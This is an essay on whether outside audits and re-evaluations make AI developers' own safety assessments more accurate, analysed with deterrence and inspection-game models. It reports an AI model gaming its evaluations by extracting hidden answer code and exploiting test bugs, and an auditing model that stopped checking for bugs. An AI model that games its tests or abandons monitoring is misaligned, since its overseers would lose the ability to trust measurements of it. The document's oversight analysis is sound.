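# Does the power to audit or re-evaluate AI systems make developers' own safety assessments more accurate?

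## What is a developer's first assessment, and what does it mean to re-evaluate it?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems usually judge the safety of those systems themselves. Before a release, their staff run tests, write up the results and decide whether the system is safe enough to offer to the public. Outsiders, such as a government institute, a non-profit laboratory or a consulting firm, sometimes examine that judgement, and some researchers want the law to require such checks. An outside check can catch mistakes, but it is harder to tell whether developers who expect one make fewer mistakes in the first place.

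A developer's *first assessment* is its own judgement of how safe its system is, together with the tests and reasoning behind that judgement. An *audit* is an outsider's examination of the developer's claims, evidence and procedures against a stated standard. A *re-evaluation* is an outsider's fresh testing of the system itself, and *outside review* covers both. Usage varies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for both, provided that the auditor has deep access to non-public information. Separate terms are useful because examining evidence and testing a system catch different mistakes.

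### What a developer produces before release

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with tighter safeguards for the general public and looser ones for vetted users. In the biology section, Anthropic measures the model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

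The evidence comes from capability tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an automated virology quiz, where human experts had averaged 0.22. It passed Anthropic's 0.80 mark on two longer planning tasks, but on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders it met every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic also asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from the model (*red teaming*) and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Based on these mixed results, Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 out of caution and judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. The company ran most of the card's evaluations in-house.

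Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a capability hold, for instance whether a determined user can talk the model past its filters. After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It then judged the safeguards sufficient under its Preparedness Framework, which it had written itself.

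Anthropic also publishes periodic *risk reports*, in which it argues how much danger all its current models pose given the protections in place. In each system card, the company then states how the new model changes that argument.

### One claim under four kinds of review

Suppose a developer concludes that its new model gives a novice no meaningful help with a dangerous biological task. (The example is invented, and Anthropic does not make this claim about Mythos 5.1.) Quiz scores alone would not support this conclusion because, as Anthropic has argued, judging a model's contribution to biological risk requires evaluations with real people. So the developer runs a trial modeled on an earlier one by Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people in Anthropic's trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring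 a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The developer in the example uses two groups of ten. The group with the model scores slightly higher, and the developer calls the difference negligible.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to conclude from a model's poor test results that it is not dangerous. The developer must have thought of every relevant route to the harm. The test must be one that any model capable of the real task would pass, because otherwise failing it is little evidence that the model is safe. And the testers must have got the model's best work out of it. Each assumption could fail here. Perhaps novices get stuck at the laboratory bench, and the trial covered only planning. Perhaps the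 model refused a fifth of the questions and nobody rephrased them. Anthropic saw occasional refusals even from a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards.

The easiest outside review is to read what the developer has published. A careful reader of the invented system card would notice how small the groups are. With two groups of ten, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations of individual scores. A 95% interval therefore extends roughly 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. That interval could include an effect large enough to lift the average novice above 80% of unaided novices, which is far from "no meaningful help".

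The reader can do this calculation only if the developer reported the group size. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed developers' biological tests and found that readers could clearly interpret the reported results only for automatically graded quizzes. Developers gave too little information about the other tests. To address this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result informed the decision.

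A reviewer with access to the logs can go further. She can read the transcripts, grading sheets and staff messages, and might find that the developer dropped the two novices who did best with the model, for "breaking protocol". The non-profit evaluator METR did related work on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and it shared non-public materials with the reviewers. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. That finding concerns Anthropic's argument rather than the model itself, so a reviewer has to examine the argument to reach it.

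Reading documents and inspecting logs are both forms of audit. Re-evaluation starts when the outsider tests the model herself. She might repeat the developer's trial with twenty new novices. Her result will probably differ from the developer's if the original graders made mistakes or if the original result looked better by chance. Repeating the trial won't correct the error if the trial measured the wrong thing.

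Or she might design new tests. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, did this for an OpenAI model. OpenAI switched off its content filters and supplied a variant of the model without trained refusals, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, the model outscored every model SecureBio had tested before. The variant without refusals also set a new high score on a DNA-screening task that the safeguarded version would not attempt. After a limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers. An evaluator who works this way could respond to the invented claim by testing whether the model helps a novice whose experiment has just failed, rather than by revisiting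 the planning exercise.

### Four ways a first assessment can be wrong

*Honest error* is the most forgivable reason a first assessment can be wrong, and the error can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an apparent case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low". In August it wrote that it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and it corrected the February rating to "low". Its search of the affected conversations found no clearly concerning misuse.

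*Too little effort* means that the developer could have found the truth with reasonable effort but did not try hard enough. For example, it might have tested ten novices when it could have afforded fifty, or allowed only one attempt per question because the launch date was fixed. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure behind this, which pushes safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. *Selective reporting* means that every sentence is true but the report as a whole is misleading. For example, the developer might run three trials and publish only the one that showed no effect. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standard governs what reports include or omit. A *false statement* is one the developer knows to be untrue, such as a claim that the novices used the model without safeguards when they used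 the filtered version.

The four kinds of review differ a good deal in which of these they can expose.

| | Reading the documents | Inspecting the logs | Repeating the tests | Designing new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | Gaps in the published reasoning | Slips in running or scoring the tests | Wrong scores and lucky results, but no flaws of design | Flawed designs and overlooked dangers |
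| **Too little effort** | Small samples, if the developer disclosed them | Few attempts, ignored refusals | Little, unless the reviewer tries harder | Abilities that the developer failed to draw out |
| **Selective reporting** | Very little | Unpublished trials, dropped participants | Little, since the reviewer repeats what the developer disclosed | A hint, when new results clash with the published ones |
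| **False statement** | Only contradictions in the text | Most cases, unless someone doctored the records | False results | False claims about the model, but not about what staff did |

Logs look like the strongest evidence of anything a developer might hide, but their reliability depends on the developer's record-keeping. In the Anthropic case, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations. An auditor reading the log of flagged traffic would have found nothing wrong, but might have noticed that a whole platform was missing by comparing the log's volume with the volume of conversations.

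Of the four faults, lies are the hardest for an auditor to catch. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the best current practice reached only the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible. So for now, a company that takes some care to deceive its auditor may well succeed.

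### When a power of review is credible

A developer has reason to write its first assessment differently only if it expects that a reviewer is likely to use the power to re-evaluate, that the reviewer can detect a wrong assessment, and that the findings would have consequences the developer cares about. In the simplest models of deterrence, the strength of the threat is the product of these three factors, so there is no threat if any of them is zero.

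It is easy to overlook how likely an audit power is to be used, because an unused power can look the same on paper as one that is used often. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not asked for one as of the August 2026 report. One such case proves little, but after a few more, the people drafting the reports would have little reason to write with that auditor in mind.

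A reviewer's ability to detect misstatements depends on access, skill and time. SecureBio agreed on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra but got four, as NPR found in its disclosure. Under the standard SecureBio follows, such a test often needs twenty or more. A shorter test lowers the *detection probability*, the chance that a review, once carried out, finds an existing misstatement. In the invented case, four days would be enough to rerun a quiz but hardly enough to recruit twenty novices, run a two-day trial and grade the plans.

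Consequences can be legal penalties, where the law provides them, but a delayed launch or a public contradiction may also hurt the developer. SecureBio publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate and does not let developers redact results to conceal unfavourable findings, which puts some pressure on them even without a regulator. All three conditions depend on what the developer believes while it is still writing its assessment, because even a formidable reviewer cannot influence the draft if nobody expects the review.

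### Correction and anticipation

If the reviewer finds the two dropped novices and the developer withdraws its claim, the review has *corrected* the first assessment. It would have been *anticipation* if the developer had kept the two novices in from the start because it expected someone to check the participant list.

There is decent evidence that developers make corrections in response to outside review. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government AI institutes found safety issues, which developers then addressed before release. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, an original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. After a pilot safety assessment, Anthropic wrote that drafting it and working with two review teams had led it to revise its threat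 models substantially and had supported changes to how it trains models. Brundage and colleagues are much more tentative about the effect of anticipating a review, writing only that it "may encourage" developers to invest earlier in stronger protections.

Corrections by reviewers do not show that the prospect of review makes developers' first assessments more accurate. Each correction shows only that a first assessment contained an error, whether or not the developer expected a review. A drop in the number of errors found from one year to the next is also weak evidence, because developers may have become more careful or reviewers may have had less time. Expecting a review could even make first assessments worse. A developer that trusts the reviewer to catch its mistakes may check less itself. It may also weaken a claim of "no meaningful help" to "no clear evidence of meaningful help", which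 is harder to refute but no more informative about the model.

To show that expecting a review affects the accuracy of a first assessment, a researcher would have to compare assessments from developers who expected a review with those from similar developers who did not, and record both before any reviewer commented. The researcher would also need an independent measure of the truth, such as a *backcheck*, an unannounced repeat measurement that tests whether an earlier report was accurate. Published system cards are poor evidence for this comparison because, when outsiders test a model before launch, the launch-day card may already contain their corrections, and the developer's own earlier draft stays inside the company.

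## When does the threat of re-evaluation make accurate reporting pay?

Becker (1974) offers a way to work out when developers who expect a check would have a reason to report more accurately. *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The assumption probably fits a large company better than a burglar, because a company can pay lawyers to work out the odds.

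### The basic condition

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is riskier than it had hoped and has to decide whether to say so. Understating the risk is worth an amount B to the developer, because it could then launch earlier or spend less on safeguards. An outside reviewer examines the assessment with probability q. If she does, she finds the misstatement with probability d, and the developer loses F, which covers the fine and any other cost of exposure. The expected cost of misreporting is therefore q·d·F, and accuracy pays if

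q·d·F > B.

Suppose B is $100m, q is 0.2 and d is 0.5. The reviewer then catches a misreporting developer one time in ten, so F has to exceed $1bn. A gain of $100m is plausible. A company with annual revenue of $20bn takes in about $385m a week, so launching two weeks early would bring in an extra $100m if it raised sales by 13% over those two weeks.

If the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models, the company with a turnover of $20bn risks a fine of at most $600m, or $60m on average. Ignoring other losses, it gains $40m on average by understating the risk. A company with a turnover of $60bn risks a fine of up to $1.8bn, or $180m on average, so it does better by reporting accurately. To deter the smaller company under the same cap, the regulator would have to raise q from 0.2 to above a third, or d from 0.5 to above 0.83.

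This comparison probably makes the cap look better than it is for large companies, because they also gain more from an early launch. If the gain is 0.5% of turnover for both companies, the larger one gains $300m and the threat of $180m no longer deters it. A company's size then makes no difference, and a 3% cap works only if the chance of getting caught is above one in six. Setting the fine as a multiple of the gain avoids this problem. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mention in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. A fine of ten times the gain deters a company if the chance of detection is just above one in ten, however large the gain. However, a regulator would have to estimate what a company gained from an early launch, whereas it can look up the company's turnover.

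Raising q means paying for more evaluators, while raising F costs the regulator very little. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders respond only to the product of the two, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. He also saw reasons for doubt. Courts may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, and I would expect a regulator

 to hesitate before imposing $10bn over two novices missing from a trial. Becker also cited people with judicial experience, who commonly hold that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its size. In his framework, that is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

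F also has to include some loss beyond forfeiting the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models an AI agent that submits its reasoning for audit, assumes that a misreporter who gets caught forfeits the gain and also pays a penalty. The condition then becomes q·d·(B + F) > B. In the example, this lowers the necessary penalty only from $1bn to $900m. But if the developer merely has to withdraw its claim, F is zero and the condition cannot hold, even if detection is certain. A review that only corrects false claims therefore gives a calculating developer no reason to avoid making them. Embarrassment or a delayed launch can serve as the penalty if the resulting loss to the developer is large enough.

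Repeated audits raise the chance of getting caught. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. This gives her a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book concludes that better detection matters more than additional auditors. But by its formula, inspecting 16 controls would raise the chance in one audit to 64%, while perfect detection in the original 8 would raise it only to 40%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether improving detection costs less than inspecting more controls. That may be true for data controls that software can check, but it is less plausible for a trial with human novices. Three years of audits also help only if the evidence survives that long,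 and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### False findings against honest developers

Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. If a reviewer wrongly faults an accurate assessment with probability a, an honest developer expects to lose q·a·F. Only the difference between the two expected losses gives it a reason to be honest, so the condition becomes

q·(d − a)·F > B.

With a = 0.1, the necessary penalty in the example rises from $1bn to $1.25bn, and an honest developer can expect to lose $25m per assessment. If the regulator tells its reviewers to be tougher, d might rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and a from 0.1 to 0.4. The reviewers would catch more misstatements, but the necessary penalty would rise to $1.67bn because the gap between d and a has narrowed. An honest developer would then expect to lose $133m per assessment, more than a dishonest one stood to gain. If the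 reviewer faults honest and dishonest developers equally often, no penalty will make accurate reporting more profitable than misstatement.

High expected losses could also drive honest developers out of the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that sees only test results can keep out non-compliant companies without losing compliant ones. They prove that, apart from a technical condition, this is possible exactly when every random mixture of failing systems also fails.

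Many checklists do not meet this requirement. Suppose a model must refuse at least 85% of dangerous requests in biology and 85% in cybersecurity. A developer has one version that refuses 100% in biology and 75% in cybersecurity, and another with the two figures reversed. Both fail, but if the developer sends each request to one of them at random, the service refuses 87.5% in each field and passes. Its test results match those of an honest competitor whose single model refuses 87.5% in both. If the regulator sees only the test results, it has to pass both services or fail both.

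### Which reports need checking

A regulator can check some assessments more often than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem between an investor and a company. Only the company knows how much its project has earned, and an audit that reveals the truth costs money, so the two agree in advance on when an audit will take place. In the best contract, the company pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it claims to have earned too little to pay. A company with good earnings cannot profit from claiming bad ones, because that claim triggers the audit.

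For AI developers, the corresponding claim is that a model poses little risk. A developer that declares its model dangerous and pays for strict safeguards resembles the borrower who pays in full. For Mythos 5.1, a regulator following Townsend's logic would spend little on checking Anthropic's cautious CB-1 classification and concentrate on Anthropic's claim that the model falls short of the higher threshold, CB-2. A developer might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, but it would then also have to pay for the safeguards.

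Townsend's basic contract requires an audit of every claim of low earnings. He also shows that random audits can leave both sides better off, since a moderate chance of an audit may deter false claims at lower cost. Das and colleagues extend the idea to many people who can choose among several false reports, such as applicants for a benefit who misstate their savings. If some valuable claims get little scrutiny, dishonest applicants will choose those. Das and colleagues therefore construct audit schemes that check claims more often when they are worth more relative to the penalty, so that no false report is much more attractive than the others. With a penalty of $2bn and d = 0.5, a false claim worth $100m requires a review rate just above 10%, and one worth $300m requires a rate just above 30%.

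This assumes that the regulator carries out the audits it has announced. When the scheme works perfectly, every low-risk claim is true, and the regulator pays for audits that only confirm those claims. It could save money by skipping the audits once the assessments have arrived. Developers who foresee this will stop taking the threat seriously.

### Why higher fines may only reduce audits

The *inspection game* models a regulator that cannot commit to a rate of inspection. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, explains it by comparing a person without an umbrella, who decides to stay at home because rain is likely, with a driver in a hurry, who decides whether to speed when the police might be patrolling. The police may respond to the driver's decision, whereas the weather does not depend on whether the person stays at home. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson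 Crusoe fallacy" for treating a responsive opponent as if he were the weather. Using the condition q·d·F > B risks this fallacy if we take q as given.

Let an audit cost the regulator c = $2m, and let catching a misreport be worth G = $20m to it, in harm avoided and public credit. If developers misreport with probability m, an audit brings in m·d·G on average. It is worth its cost only if m is above c/(d·G), which is 2/(0.5 × 20), or 20%. Developers, for their part, misreport only if the audit rate is below B/(d·F), which is also 20% when the fine is $1bn. (The two figures match by coincidence.)

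The only equilibrium is for developers to misreport 20% of the time and the regulator to audit 20% of assessments, because neither side then has a reason to change. If developers misreported more often than that, the regulator would audit everyone, and developers would do better to report accurately. If they never misreported, the regulator would stop auditing, and developers would benefit from misreporting again.

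If the fine doubled to $2bn and the audit rate stayed the same, every developer would report accurately. But then the regulator would find no misreporting and cut back on audits, until the rate fell to 10% and misreporting became worthwhile again. The regulator does not consider the fine when deciding whether to audit, so it would still tolerate a misreporting rate of up to 20%.

| Fine | Audit rate without commitment | Misreporting without commitment | Binding audit rate that would stop misreporting |
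|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 20% | 20% | just above 20% |
| $2bn | 10% | 20% | just above 10% |
| $4bn | 5% | 20% | just above 5% |

Auditors catch two misreports per hundred assessments when the fine is $1bn, and one when it is $2bn. A regulator could therefore announce that detected misreporting had halved, even though the true rate had not changed.

The regulator's own costs and benefits do change the rate of misreporting. The rate falls to 10% if audits cost $1m instead of $2m, and to 12.5% if d rises to 0.8. It rises if the regulator fears troubling an innocent company. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes this as a loss to the regulator in a version of the game where audits always reveal the truth. In that version, with the same c and G, misreporting would be 10%, but it would rise to 28% if the regulator also lost $5m in standing whenever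 it audited an honest developer.

A binding audit rate removes the problem because the regulator can no longer cut back when it finds nothing. Suppose the law requires audits of 25% of assessments and the fine is $1bn. Misreporting then costs developers $125m on average and gains them $100m, so they report accurately. The audits cost $500,000 per assessment, $100,000 more than at the 20% rate without commitment, and misreporting in the model falls from 20% to zero. Higher fines also become useful again, since a $2bn fine would deter misreporting at half the audit rate. Das and colleagues prove more generally that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help a regulator that commits in advance.

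The commitment to audit has to last through years when the audits find nothing and a legislature is most tempted to cut the budget. A fixed audit rate in law, a public random draw and separate funding would all make the commitment harder to abandon. The audits could also be given to a body with its own reasons to carry them out, although how to reward it is a separate problem. A discretionary power like that of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't assure developers that audits will continue.

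It is unclear how closely real regulators and companies follow the inspection game. According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishments in laboratory experiments reduce inspection, as the game predicts, but also deter offenders more than it predicts. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that penalties do affect offending in finite populations. That might matter for AI, where only a few companies build the most capable systems.

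The result also depends on the regulator gaining nothing from a larger fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models checks on whether AI companies have removed data from their models, with an auditor that values fine revenue as well as compliance. If the regulator in the example kept the $1bn fine, an audit would be worthwhile even if only 0.4% of developers misreported, and a larger fine would lower that percentage further. But with a false-finding rate of 0.1, auditing a developer known to be honest would also bring in $100m on average and cost $2m, so the regulator would have a strong incentive to keep auditing and little incentive to reduce its false findings.

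Agarwal and colleagues also saw monitoring collapse in an experiment with language models. They trained one model to write code and a second to write tests that exposed bugs in the code. Either model could abstain. With one fixed set of rewards, the coding model improved and the auditing model lost its incentive to look for bugs. At one point it abstained 99.7% of the time, and most of the remaining bugs went unnoticed. Adjusting the rewards during training avoided the collapse. The experiment shows that the problem can arise without bad faith by the auditor, but it is weak evidence of how often government agencies lose interest, because it used a small system and rewards chosen by the researchers.

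### Careless error

So far the developer has known the truth and decided whether to report it. Many wrong assessments come from too little effort instead, and there the developer has to decide how hard to look. A penalty gives it a reason to work harder if

q·F·(fall in the chance of a fault finding) > cost of the extra work,

where the fall is measured for an assessment that a reviewer does examine.

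If q = 0.2, d = 0.5, a = 0.1 and F = $1.25bn, an error adds $100m to the developer's expected losses, so each percentage point off the chance of error is worth $1m. If a second trial with novices costs $3m and cuts the chance of error from 30% to 20%, it reduces expected losses by $10m, so the developer runs it. If a third trial costs another $3m but cuts the chance of error only from 20% to 18%, it reduces expected losses by just $2m, so the developer doesn't run it. The threat of re-evaluation has made the assessment more accurate, but it is still far from reliable, with a 20% chance of error.

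The same calculation gives very different results for different kinds of work. If the reviewer will merely repeat the biology trial that covered only planning, more careful grading protects the developer from a finding of fault but a better-designed trial does not, so the developer will probably spend the extra money on grading. The threat can therefore improve the grading, which the reviewer can check, while leaving the larger error in the trial's design.

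The legal standard matters for the same reason. If the regulator penalises wrong conclusions, the developer gains from any work that makes its conclusion more likely to be right, as long as the reviewer could detect an error. If the regulator penalises poor procedure, the developer gains from following the procedure, which improves accuracy only if the procedure is good. If the regulator penalises only statements that the developer knew to be false, further testing can increase the developer's risk of a penalty, because a worrying result in its files turns an innocent mistake into a knowing one unless the developer reports it.

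No penalty can deter some errors, because nobody at the company suspects there is anything to look for. Anthropic's failure to consider its contractor platforms was one such error. A larger expected fine might have justified a broader search for overlooked risks, but the staff still would not have known where to look.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The condition puts no limit on the F a regulator can set, but a company cannot lose more than it has. If a regulator could collect at most $500m from a young developer, then with a one-in-ten chance of detection the expected penalty is at most $50m, however large the fine set in law. Becker's cheap policy of rare checks and very large fines fails for such a company. Limited losses also encourage the company to gamble, because it keeps the whole gain if it succeeds but pays only part of the penalty if it fails. The regulator then needs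 more frequent and more thorough reviews, or a penalty that does not depend on the company's cash, such as suspending the model's release.

This limit matters most where the possible harm is largest. A developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe might face claims far larger than its assets, and once claims exceed its assets, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Penalising a false assessment before any harm occurs helps somewhat, because the company still has money to lose.

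B depends on competition. If a rival is about to launch, an early release may be worth $400m instead of $100m, and the necessary penalty in the basic example rises from $1bn to $4bn. A regulator that estimates B when competition is weak is therefore likely to set the penalty too low for periods when developers are racing to launch. B may also depend on what rivals report. Suppose understating risk is worth $80m when everyone else reports accurately, but $150m when everyone else understates risk and launches early. An expected penalty of $100m would then keep developers accurate if they all already were, but it would be too small to make them start. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a coordination game of this kind between companies and suggests mandatory minimum standards to remove the bad outcome. In this example, enforcing those standards would take an expected penalty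 of more than $150m, at least until companies came to expect accurate reports from each other.

The hardest case is one where competent reviewers cannot agree on what the right answer was. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The model often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it exploited bugs in the test environment.

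METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. (No such rule exists in this form, and OpenAI made no false claim here.) A developer could report 11.3 hours, and a re-evaluator could get 71 from the same attempts by scoring cheating differently. If the developer may choose how to score cheating, the re-evaluator will struggle to prove a misstatement, so d falls. If the re-evaluator may choose after seeing the results, she can fault a developer that followed the usual method in good faith, so a rises. Either way, the gap between d and a narrows, and if it closes,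 a larger fine cannot make up for it.

Setting the scoring method before the test would help, but it would not settle every dispute. Even under the usual method, METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so a 20-hour threshold would fall well inside it. METR also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a rule would have to specify those too.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well have been the best available evidence, but it made METR's judgement partly dependent on OpenAI's own results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's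 review and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The power to block conclusions weakens deterrence even if OpenAI never uses it, because a developer has less to fear from an unfavourable finding that it can suppress.

One way to handle disputed measurements is to decide in advance which side unresolved doubt will count against. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* finds that partial checks can be enough when the auditor also rejects claims it cannot verify. A regulator could apply this to AI developers by requiring the stronger safeguards whenever the evidence fails to show that a model is below the threshold. Developers would then gain nothing from keeping a measurement ambiguous and would have a reason to build tests that reviewers trust. The drawback is that a developer whose model is safe but hard to measure would have to adopt unnecessary safeguards.

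## What do companies do in advance when they expect to be checked?

*Advance compliance* means the changes a company makes before a check because it expects one. Some of these changes make the company's own safety assessment more accurate, and others only make it harder to fault. Both kinds lower the expected penalty, so a company that cares only about the penalty will choose whichever is cheaper.

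### Changes that could make an assessment more accurate

A developer can fix its test plan before it sees any results. In the invented biology trial, it would specify how many novices take part, what counts as breaking protocol and how large a difference counts as meaningful help. Fixing the plan early mainly prevents selective reporting. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that can calculate the same figure in five ways and reports the most favourable result. No single method is biased, but the company's reports come out about 4.5 percentage points too high on average. It would lose that advantage if it had to name its method in advance. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI developer fixed its plan in advance, because a plan kept inside the company could have been written after the results came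 in.

Complete logs make it riskier to drop participants or lie about a test, and they help staff find their own mistakes. However, companies that expect a review do not always keep good logs. Anthropic's logs had a gap on the contractor platforms while outside reviewers were reading its February 2026 risk report.

Stating assumptions helps developers catch honest mistakes, especially flaws in the design of a test. Once a developer writes "we assume that novices who cannot plan the work cannot do it", a colleague can object. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to list their assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. They think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. For instance, a developer that watches for early signs of a dangerous ability assumes that the signs will appear well before the ability does, but nobody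 can yet predict how long that gap will be. Their paper is a proposal, so it does not show that developers who expect a review examine their assumptions more carefully.

The evidence is better for internal review, in which a company looks for its own mistakes before an outsider does. This can reduce both honest error and lack of effort. The evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose 1995 Audit Policy encourages companies to find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that Short also found that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better, but only under certain conditions. These findings suggest that outside pressure can prompt internal checks. They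 are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a facility that reports more violations may be looking harder or may have more of them. It is also easier to establish that a facility breached an environmental permit than to measure how much an AI model helps a novice.

The prospect of review also gives safety staff an argument for more time, which helps when assessments are inaccurate because too little effort goes into them. In the earlier example, a second trial cost $3m and cut the expected penalty by $10m, so the safety team could justify it on financial grounds. But if launching two weeks early is worth $100m, each day of delay costs about $7m, so the trial pays for itself only if it delays the launch by no more than about a day. A team that needs two more weeks would need a much larger expected penalty to justify the delay, or a rule that forbids release until the work is done.

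### Preparing for a known test or date

A company that knows the test can prepare for that test alone. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test. An AI developer that knows which 200 dangerous prompts a reviewer will send could take a milder step and train the model to refuse those 200. The reviewer would then learn little from the refusal rate about how the model responds to other prompts.

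The remedy is to vary the test and keep its contents secret. But nobody outside the reviewer's team can criticise a secret test before it is used, and a badly designed one will produce false findings against honest developers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the subjects and scoring rules in advance but hold back the questions.

A known date creates a similar problem, and a study of banks shows how large it can be. On 23 October 2013, the European Central Bank announced that it would review the assets of 130 banks as they stood on 31 December, which gave the banks about ten weeks to change what the reviewers would see. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) compares the 25 German banks under review with the 25 largest German banks that were not, using German registers that record each bank's securities every month and its larger loans every quarter.

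After the announcement, compared with the other banks, the reviewed banks increased their top-rated bonds relative to riskier ones by about 3.5% and shifted their lending towards safer firms by about 2.6%. Abbassi and colleagues estimate the total shift at €53.5bn, or 29% of the reviewed banks' equity.

The researchers found no such shift at the end of 2012 or 2014, so ordinary year-end tidying of the books does not explain the result. They did find one again at the end of 2015, the reference date for the next round of stress tests. The reviewed banks were much bigger than the others, but the effect was even larger among banks of similar size.

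Once the review was over, the reviewed banks went back to riskier bonds, and by the summer of 2014 their mix of safe and risky bonds was no longer measurably different from before the announcement. Their lending, however, was still tilted towards safer firms in September 2014, when the main data end. Banks can trade bonds quickly, but they can return to risky lending only as risky borrowers apply for loans.

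More than three-quarters of the shift in the study outlasted the review, since loans made up €41bn of the estimated €53.5bn. The phrase "dressing up for the regulator" therefore describes only part of what happened. The shift also hurt riskier firms that had relied on the reviewed banks. They lost credit, and their sales and employment were lower for more than three years.

The banks may have reported their assets on 31 December accurately, but the review still gave a misleading picture of the bonds they held during the rest of the year. An AI developer could likewise tighten its content filters for a review and loosen them a month later, so even an accurate report on them would soon be out of date. Changes that are slow to reverse, such as retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests, are probably more like the loans.

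Irregular timing makes temporary good behaviour harder. Burnat and Davidson's simulation covers twelve rounds of reporting, with an auditor who checks some rounds and flags any report that differs from the truth by more than sampling error would allow. They wrote five ways of gaming the audits and tried them against several audit policies. These were the results with an audit every third round, except where the table mentions a change:

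| What the simulated company does | When the auditor catches it |
|---|---|
| Adds five percentage points to every report | At the first audit |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Usually at the first audit |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | About halfway through, on average |
| Cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds five points | Never, unless the auditor sets a minimum sample size |
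| Adds five points only in rounds without an audit | Never if it knows the dates |

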